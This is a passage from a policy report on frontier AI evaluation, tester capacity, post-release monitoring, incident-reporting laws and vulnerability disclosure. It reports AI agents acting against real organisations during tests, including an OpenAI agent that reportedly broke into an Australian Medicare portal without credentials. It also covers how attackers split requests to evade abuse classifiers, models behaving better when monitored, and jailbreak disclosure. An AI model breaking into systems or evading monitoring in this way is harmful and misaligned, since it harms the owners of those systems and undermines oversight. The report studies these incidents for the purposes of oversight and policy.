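This calculation gives the wrong result if the new model saw the answers to the anchor questions in training. Suppose it would otherwise have got only 60% of the anchors right. Its odds would then have been 1.5, so the new questions are only 2.25 times as difficult as the anchors, and the old model would score about 31% on them. The real progress was 9 points, but the leak made it look like 26.

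Evaluators can avoid some of these assumptions by running both tests on the same models. In one exercise, AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one by testing seven models on both, over 122 runs. This approach is slower and more expensive, and it requires access to the old models, which developers eventually retire. Evaluators can keep copies of open-weight models indefinitely, so these could serve as fixed reference points, much like the standard samples that NIST supplies to laboratories.

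That exercise also led AISI to change its test conditions. After some agents used their internet access to act against real people and organisations, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The models had no internet access when they attacked Zero Energy, so their results are not strictly comparable with those from ranges where models could look things up.

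Changes like this are a good reason to give tests version numbers. A test needs a new number when evaluators change its questions, its scoring, or the tools or amount of computation a model may use. AISI caps its narrower cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so that results stay comparable over time. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task at which they would start to fail, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The longest task, which takes a human 12 hours, is now too short. It would be sensible to publish one score at the old cap to show the trend, and another at a realistic limit to show the risk.

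Secret questions last longer than public ones, and CAISI's version of CVE-Bench includes private tasks. If a model does much better on public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen the public answers. But secret questions also need to be replaced regularly, because evaluators may expose them to the developer each time they send them to a model on the developer's servers. If evaluators replaced a quarter of the questions every three months, no question would stay in use for more than a year, and the questions kept each time would serve as anchors.

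### Who revises official tests

Official schemes differ in who has to notice that a test is out of date and who replaces it.

| Scheme | Status | Who updates the tests or guidance | What prompts an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance on evaluation | Voluntary guidance | NIST, after public comment on a draft | NIST's own judgement |
| Classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | Order in force, developer access voluntary | Federal agencies | A general duty to "develop and maintain" it |
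| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, tied to a law in force | Each developer, for its own tests | Advances in the state of the art |
| China's standard for generative AI services | Recommended national standard, in force | Each service provider, for its own question bank | A prescribed interval |

NIST's procedure is the most open and probably the slowest. NIST published draft guidance on managing the risk of AI misuse in July 2024, took comments, and issued a second draft in January 2025. OpenAI released its first reasoning models between the two drafts. This delay is tolerable for general advice on method but would be a serious problem for a set of test questions.

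The agencies responsible for the classified benchmark can change it without public comment. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies are maintaining it well, or whether a model that scored below the threshold in August would cross it in December because the test had changed.

The EU Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, so the standard rises as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. But the developer first judges what counts as state of the art, and the AI Office may disagree only after the developer has finished testing.

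China's standard, GB/T 45654-2025, asks providers to keep at least 2,000 test questions, mainly to check whether a service produces content the authorities prohibit. It is the only one of the four schemes with a fixed schedule for refreshing the questions. An inspector can easily check whether a provider has kept to the schedule, but a provider could do so by rewording old questions.

### Quick revision and due process

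A test that evaluators can change overnight is hard to prepare for. If a failing result can block a release, a developer whose model fails a week-old test will reasonably ask whether the test is valid and whether competitors faced the same one. Public notice and comment would let developers object beforehand, but the test might be obsolete by the time the process ended.

The usual reply is that a regulator could take public comments on which abilities matter, what level of each is too high, and how evaluators may revise a test. Evaluators could then replace individual questions without seeking comments again, as exam boards do. They would run new questions alongside the old ones for one round of testing before the new ones counted. American agencies with good cause can also issue an interim rule that takes effect immediately and take comments afterwards.

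This doesn't fully answer the objection, since the choice of questions can decide whether a model passes. A developer would still need a quick way to contest a result. The objection is much weaker for CAISI and AISI, because they can't block a release. It is stronger for the classified benchmark, because the NSA can designate a model even if the developer has refused access to it.

### Secrecy and outside checking

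Secret tests are harder to train for, and cyber and biology questions may be dangerous to publish. But outsiders can't correct a test they can't see. FutureHouse could find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public, and readers know about the router error in Zero Energy only because AISI disclosed it. The same mistake in a classified test could lead the government to designate a model on faulty evidence.

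Defenders of secrecy can reply that checking doesn't have to be public. Reviewers with security clearances could inspect the questions and rerun a sample of the tests, which is roughly the role the Federation of American Scientists proposes for federally funded research centres. The agencies could also publish the version number, the date of each revision and the error rate reviewers found, without revealing any questions.

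Evaluators could publish questions once they stop using them, but this is safer in some fields than in others. A hacking task built on a software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once nearly everyone has installed the fix. A question about making a pathogen more transmissible may stay dangerous for decades, so outside checks of biology tests will have to rely much more on cleared reviewers.

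## Whether public evaluators can keep pace with releases

Suppose every new frontier model had to go through a government evaluation. Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, gives the number of evaluations under way at once: the average number in progress equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. If six developers each release eight models a year and a review takes 30 days, the average is:

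48 × 30 / 365 ≈ 3.9 evaluations

If evaluators review 48 models a year and each review takes 60 days, they would have an average of 7.9 reviews running at once. If each model also gets two updates that count as substantial modifications, the total rises to 144 reviews a year. Evaluators would then have almost 12 running at once with 30-day reviews and about 24 with 60-day reviews.

Eight releases a year is a reasonable assumption. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, if each review took 30 days, Google alone would have an average of about 2.4 reviews under way at once. The company may slow down again, but evaluators have to cope with busy weeks as well as average ones.

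For this reason the average understates the staff needed. If each team tests one model at a time, three teams could finish 36 or 37 reviews a year, and the backlog would grow by nearly a dozen models annually. Four teams could barely keep up on average and would have almost no slack to catch up after a cluster of releases. If releases come at random and review times vary widely around 30 days, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives an average wait of more than a year before a review starts with four teams. The wait falls to about 15 days with five teams and about 4 with six. An agency that wants to start promptly therefore needs about 50% more teams than Little's law gives. Some teams will sometimes have no model to test, and they could spend that time building new tests.

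CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or roughly two a month since its first agreements with developers, compared with four a month in the example. Some of those evaluations may not have been full reviews.

### What the budgets pay for

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's budget office, gives the latest official figures. The president's request for fiscal 2027, which began in October, would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. Other accounts give slightly different figures for current funding. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The think tank IFP arrives at $15 million by adding part of a loan from a federal technology fund.

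The increase is still only a request. Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 by 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), and a stopgap law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. Such stopgaps usually cover most agencies, so CAISI is probably still working with roughly its old budget. The House's version of the 2027 budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, to $725.4 million. If CAISI's increase came out of that smaller sum, other parts of NIST would lose even more.

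Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law, H.R. 9363, provides $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the right figure was. IFP, which has made the most detailed estimate, puts the cost at $26 million a year for a "limited" CAISI that could run basic evaluations and $84 million for one that could carry out everything in the administration's AI Action Plan.

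IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The table divides each budget by that figure to show how many technical employees it could pay for if none of the money went to computing or contractors.

| CAISI's yearly funding | Status | Technical staff it could pay for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Enacted for fiscal 2026 | 29 | FedScoop |
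| $20 million | Bill, approved in committee | 57 | FedScoop |
| $28 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 80 | Gates and Szakal |
| $84 million | Think-tank estimate of the need | 240 | IFP |
| $100 million | Withdrawn amendment | 286 | FedScoop |

If each review needed eight people full time, which is only a guess, staffing six teams would cost about $17 million a year. That is more than CAISI's entire current budget, which also has to pay for writing guidance, designing tests and studying Chinese models. The $28 million request would cover six teams but leave little for this other work.

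Even the $84 million estimate may be too low. IFP assumes that evaluators can build most of their tests early and use them for many years before a major update, but AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests otherwise. IFP's allowance for computing also comes to a little under $6 million a year. This may be enough for many cyber tests, since a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, but testers have to pay for many long attempts to find a model's limits.

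AISI is much better funded than CAISI, whose budget is about one-eighth the size, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put AISI's budget at around $80 million a year. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Both funding ratios could be right if Transformer counted the loan. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for AISI, without saying over how many years. On these figures, AISI is already about as large as the fully equipped CAISI that IFP proposes. According to IFP, the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of the government budget.

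Even with more money, hiring more testers would take time. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the specialists CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and he suggested bringing them in for "tours of duty". IFP bases its model on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and says senior researchers would need more. Testers who work on classified evaluations also need security clearances, which often take months to get. There seems to be no public count of cleared evaluators in either country.

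Politics has made hiring harder in the United States. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director, partly because of the administration's dislike of Anthropic, according to Transformer. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, so his removal will have put some of them off joining. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They might have more influence there, but would presumably do less testing.

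### Testing fewer models, or testing them faster

With too few people to test everything, evaluators can rank models by risk and test only the most worrying ones. AISI already seems to do something like this. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it tests models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is sensible because another model at a familiar level of ability usually adds little danger. But evaluators have to rank a model before testing it, so they rely on its training compute, its benchmark scores and what the developer tells them. A small model with unusual skill in biology could rank low on all of these.

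A short test of every model would give evaluators better information for the ranking. Suppose each of the 48 models gets a three-day screening and a quarter of them go on to a 30-day review. The average number of evaluations in progress would fall from 3.9 to about 1.4, which even a small agency could manage. But the screening will miss some dangerous models. If four of the 48 were dangerous and the screening caught three-quarters of them, one dangerous model a year would reach the public without a full review.

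The misses would probably be systematic. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises AISI's warning in July that cheaper evaluations can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A screening therefore needs a low bar for sending a model on to a full review, which puts more models back in the queue.

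Automation shortens reviews. If it cut them from 30 days to 20, the average number in progress would fall to 2.6. Automated tests can also run on several models in a busy week, when a human team could not. But running the tests is often quick already, as it was with Zero Energy. Evaluators spend more of their effort designing tests, trying tools and prompts to bring out a model's best performance, and reviewing what it did. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it guessed an answer or failed because the question was flawed.

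AI systems can take over some of that reading, as CAISI's transcript reviewers do. They are best at finding kinds of cheating already described to them, so an agency that relied on them heavily would be most likely to miss the new behaviour it most needed to find. Automation therefore seems most useful for repeat tests of modified versions, where evaluators know roughly what to expect and mainly want to see what has changed.

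### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act and Dario Amodei's proposals would both place evaluators inside the companies. Embedded evaluators can begin work while a model is in training, learn the company's systems once instead of at every release, and examine models the company uses only internally. They could then complete much of a 30-day review before the developer finishes the model.

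However, embedding staff makes it harder to move them between companies as the work shifts. In the earlier example, six teams that could each take the next model from any company kept the average wait to about 4 days. If each team belonged to one developer, the average wait would be about 58 days under the same assumptions, because a team at OpenAI with nothing to test could not help when Google released four models in a row. The real difference would be smaller because companies do not release their models at random and can space them out, but some added delay is unavoidable. A reserve team that moved between companies would reduce it.

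Evaluators embedded in a company's offices come to depend on its staff for information and goodwill, and some will hope for a job there. Bank regulators who place examiners inside large banks have the same problem, and they often move examiners to another bank after a few years. A public AI evaluator could also rotate its staff, though each move would lose some of the knowledge that made embedding them worthwhile.

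### Private evaluators and who pays them

Independent verification organizations could add capacity without waiting for Congress to increase CAISI's budget. Developers would pay them, and they could offer salaries well above the federal scale. But they would recruit from the same small group of specialists as CAISI, so they might hire some of their staff away from it in the first few years. They would also need staff with security clearances for any test that used classified information.

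The obvious objection is that an evaluator will go easy on the company that pays it. Supporters reply that the payment can be independent of the result, as in Anthropic's draft bill, but the evaluator would still want the developer to hire it again.

There is fairly good evidence that a stronger separation works. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under that arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

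The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund achieved by itself. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also much simpler than repeating a frontier evaluation, in which two competent teams can honestly reach different results. Even so, AI regulators could copy the main features. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, the government would assign the evaluators, and CAISI would repeat a sample of their tests. Developers would dislike showing an unreleased model to a firm they had not chosen. CAISI would need enough skilled staff to do the checking, though repeating one evaluation in ten takes far fewer people than doing all of them.

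Government evaluators can have a milder version of the same conflict. IFP suggests a NIST Foundation, which would let industry and philanthropies support units such as CAISI. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing to up to £200 million in model credits for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to HM Treasury. That lab is separate from AISI and will work on detecting biological threats, so the credits don't compromise any evaluation. But an evaluator that depended on gifts of that size from the companies it tested would have a conflict of interest even if it received no money.

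### Dividing the work between countries

If two governments trust each other's results, each can test half the models. In the example, that would leave each with about two evaluations in progress instead of four. They could also divide the work by subject, with one building cyber ranges and the other testing chemistry. Either way, they lose the second opinion that comes from two teams testing the same model.

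The American and British institutes have planned to cooperate from the beginning. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that when the US institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, it intended to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the developers. The two countries also intend to combine their expertise in measurement and evaluations, according to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* (September 2025).

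In September 2026 the White House put this cooperation in doubt. Its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Politico reporting summarised by Mint. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

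Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost all access to new models.

The American reasoning has some merit, since a model that can break into government networks endangers any government that has not yet prepared for it. But if each country needs 30 days, a developer that must wait for the Americans to finish before the British start can launch only after 60 days, instead of the 30 it would take if both tested at once. Few companies would delay a launch by a month for a voluntary British test, so AISI would often get the model at release or later. Any backlog in Washington would delay the British tests too, even if AISI had staff free.

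The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced it the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was confident AISI could test the latest generation of models, but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

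As of December 2026, the two governments can again test a model at the same time, as long as the developer agrees and the White House doesn't change its mind. This uncertainty makes it risky to divide subjects strictly between them. If Britain relied on the United States for all its chemistry testing, or the United States relied on Britain for its cyber testing, a similar dispute could leave one of them without results just before a major release. It would be safer for each to keep a small team in every important field and share results, test designs and the most expensive ranges, even though this saves less work than a strict division.

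## What developers must monitor and report after release

Government evaluators usually see a new model for a few weeks, while its developer can learn from how customers use it for as long as it stays on the market. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system once it is in use, continuously or through repeated checks. CAISI held three workshops on it in spring 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that people across the industry agree on the need for monitoring. But there are no trusted standards for it, and participants were often unsure what to measure or what to do when they found something odd.

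### How developers watch a deployed model

Developers can't read every conversation, so they start by sampling. A random sample shows common uses well but often misses rare ones. If one conversation in a million involves help with a weapon, a developer would have to check about 3 million random conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Developers look for rare abuse by running classifiers on all the traffic they can see. For any developer with a large product, the main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a day's 100 million conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. A slower, more accurate model could then check the flagged conversations. If it dismissed 99%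 of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, human reviewers would get about 1,080 conversations a day, 81 of them dangerous.

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time will miss an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and asks them from several accounts. To catch this, the developer has to link the accounts, for example through payment details, internet addresses or nearly identical prompts. A careful attacker can avoid most of these links, and the developer can mistake people who share an office network for a coordinated group.

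Developers need to log an agent's actions as well as its text, including every command it runs, website it opens and file it changes, because the final answer may not show how the agent got its information. Rao and colleagues found that such logs are hard to assemble when a system runs across many machines. Agents also have no standard identifier yet, so website owners often can't tell whose agent has visited.

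Users, researchers and victims notice problems that developers miss. Developers collect these people's reports through complaint forms, security mailboxes and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws), but these channels don't always work well. Most people ignore pop-up surveys, and one workshop participant still didn't know where to report a problem with a model's behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and participants complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage.

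A model's behaviour may also change over time because the developer updates it or customers start using it differently. Developers can rerun a fixed set of prompts every day and compare the answers, repeating each prompt often enough to tell a real change from random variation. Answers to customers are harder to judge, because it may be a long time before anyone knows the correct one.

### What real use reveals and what stays hidden

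Real use reveals rare failures because there is so much of it. A failure that occurs once in ten million tasks will almost certainly not appear in a test of 10,000, but it would happen about ten times a day in a product that handles 100 million tasks daily. Customers connect models to software that no evaluator thought of, and hold conversations that last for weeks. Monitoring can also show who the users are, which matters because mediocre medical advice is more worrying if half the people asking for it are nurses.

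Live traffic also shows how a model behaves when it has no particular reason to suspect a test, though a model that knows its developer monitors it could still behave better than it otherwise would. When monitoring reveals a new failure, evaluators can turn it into a test for the next model.

The developer can't see all of this traffic, however. Some business customers negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the developer deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. A classifier can still screen the text during processing, but nobody can search it later for a pattern the classifier wasn't built to detect. Ordinary encryption doesn't hide prompts from the company running the model, which has to decrypt them before the model can process them. But if a cloud provider runs the model for the customer on protected hardware, the developer may see none of the traffic.

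These limits exist for good reasons. A hospital or law firm could hardly use a model if its maker kept and read everything. Privacy terms also restrict what the developer can pass on. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that the developer can't legally share without consent. But when a developer reports that it has found no serious abuse, the statement covers only the traffic it was able to inspect, which includes none of the use of downloaded copies of an open-weight model. It would help if developers published what share of the total they could inspect.

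Monitoring is expensive and can produce evidence against the company that pays for it. Participants in CAISI's workshops mentioned the lack of incentives to report incidents, and said that many organisations don't check whether users are breaking their terms of service.

### What counts as a reportable incident

Among the rules covered here, only the European ones directly require developers to monitor their models. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers collect information after release by methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.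 The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies that decline to sign the Code, such as Meta, must show that they comply with the Act in some other way, according to METR (2026).

No American federal law requires AI developers to report incidents in general. Three states do require it, and they use nearly the same definition. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

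- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

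A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition therefore leaves out most near misses. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item until someone was hurt. Only the item on deception applies before any harm occurs.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition. It covered, for example, a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced it with California's wording but kept a much shorter deadline. Illinois's law is similar and takes effect the same day, 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar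 on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Reportable incident | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
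| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, tied to a law in force | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
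| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A reporting deadline's starting point matters nearly as much as its length. A developer in California could argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until it has finished investigating. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a long internal inquiry doesn't postpone the report. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

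The public will learn little from these reports, because all three states exempt them from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

None of the three laws directly requires a developer to look for incidents. A large developer only has to do what it has promised in its own safety framework. Illinois's annual audits could add some pressure from 2028. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the audits cover the framework requirements, which are separate from the duty to report. An auditor could still check whether the developer does the monitoring it promised. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor's report must include "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls". The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report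 within 30 days of receiving it.

Federal law could still replace these rules. Each state lets developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard once the state has designated one. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would override the three laws on incident reporting, transparency and audits. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the July text didn't make this override depend on the new federal duties, so the override could survive even if a court struck down the duties.

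### The White House accord

In an accord reached with Trump on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to give the staff who do this enough authority. They also agreed to audits and board oversight. Microsoft is not a signatory. The accord isn't legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

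The September text set no dates. On 3 December the companies met with the administration's AI task force, and the White House then published a timetable, which CNA (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for introducing controls so that its models don't access digital systems "in unexpected ways".
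- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also internal, so a company could meet every listed date without the public learning anything about how its models behave. None of the published commitments requires a company to report incidents to governments or victims.

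Still, the dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor and which one. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

### The Medicare portal breach

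In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal evaluation, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

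The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government still treated the intrusion itself as serious.

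The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The breach therefore went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI took at least 29 more to report it, for a total of 83. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 because it starts from the American date.) OpenAI attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal*.

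The next table shows the latest date each rule would have allowed for a report, counting from 12 August, if the rule had been in force and had covered the breach. It also includes a stricter scheme from *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025). Under that scheme, developers would write a "national security case" for each model before deployment, and would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened a claim in it.

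| Rule | In force in August 2026 | Would it have covered the breach? | Latest report | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that signed it | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Almost certainly not | 27 August | 14 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Almost certainly not | 15 August | 26 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Almost certainly not | 15 August | 26 |
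| 24-hour proposal | No | Only if the national security case covered internal agents | 13 August | 28 |

The event falls outside the state laws' definitions of an incident. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and although the agent got around the portal's blocks, there is no report that it deceived OpenAI. California's law, the only one of the three in force at the time, therefore set no deadline for OpenAI to report it.

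The European case is less clear. OpenAI has signed the Code, and by 12 August the Commission had had the power to investigate and fine providers for ten days. The AI Office could reasonably regard an attack on a government server as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could reply that the agent obtained only aggregate statistics and file names, that no European was affected, and that the system was internal. The argument that it was internal would be weaker if the agent ran on a version of a model already on the European market, because the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards.

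Even if filed on time, a report under any of these rules would have gone to a government other than Australia's. California may pass reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government, and state agencies, but its law doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office will be allowed, but not required, to share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include Australia's government. Data-breach laws don't fill this gap well because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and Services Australia didn't know that anyone had broken in. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government is investigating why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

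Earlier notice would have let Services Australia start closing the flaw in the portal up to four weeks sooner. The flaw let an intruder in without a password, and other attackers might have found it too. But the 24-hour rule would only have cut the total delay from 83 days to 55, because all of these deadlines start when the developer notices the incident. OpenAI found this one in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, which it began after its agent's attack on Hugging Face became public in July. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a less conscientious developer a reason not to search its old logs. Watching the agent's network activity during the evaluation might have stopped the intrusion within minutes, and would have done more for Australia than any of the deadlines.

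The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public learned of it on 24 September. The American state laws are better here because each requires a named office to set up a way to receive reports and to review them.

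A simple way to cover a case like this would be to require developers to notify the owner of any system their agent enters without permission. As in New York, the 72-hour deadline would start once the developer reasonably believes this has happened. Because agents try to enter so many systems, the duty could flood owners with trivial notices. Limiting it to cases in which the agent got past an access control would exclude most of those notices and would still have covered the Medicare portal. Singer and colleagues argue more generally that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

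Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. An Australian task force is examining whether the breach was a crime. A crime may be hard to establish if the offence requires intent, since OpenAI maintains that its models took actions it did not intend. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

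## Who has to fix a vulnerability, and who can compel it

After the Medicare breach, Services Australia had to fix the vulnerability in its portal, since nobody else could change the code, and only OpenAI could make its agent less likely to break into websites. The portal vulnerability was a bug in ordinary software, and the software industry has had decades to work out how to report and repair such bugs. For vulnerabilities in a model or its safeguards, the procedures are newer and patchier, and it is often unclear who has to act.

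### How ordinary software companies handle reports

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that can repair it, then keeps quiet for a set period, often 90 days, while the company confirms the flaw and prepares a patch. The finder and the company then publish the flaw so that customers know to update. If the company does nothing, the finder may publish anyway when the period ends, and companies often act because they expect this.

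Two public systems make the bargain easier to keep. The CVE list gives each known flaw a number and records which versions of a product have it. CVSS, a scoring system, rates severity from 0 to 10 based on factors such as whether an attacker needs a password first. A hospital can look up the number, check whether its own version is affected, and decide whether to patch tonight or next month. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can warn them all privately and help them agree on a publication date.

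This works less well for models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data shape a machine-learning model more than a programmer's logic does, so its flaws are often harder to pinpoint, though they can be easy to exploit.

### From finder to publication

A government tester usually has a named contact at the company, but an outside researcher may have nobody to write to. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reports. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks.

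Researchers also risk losing their accounts when they report a jailbreak, because proving that it works normally requires getting the model to produce something its terms of service prohibit. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, even though the companies can usually fix them once they know. Customers may see only a strange answer and not know that an attacker caused it. A rival developer has the skill to find serious flaws, but it might prefer to embarrass its competitor, or stay silent because the same attack works on its own model.

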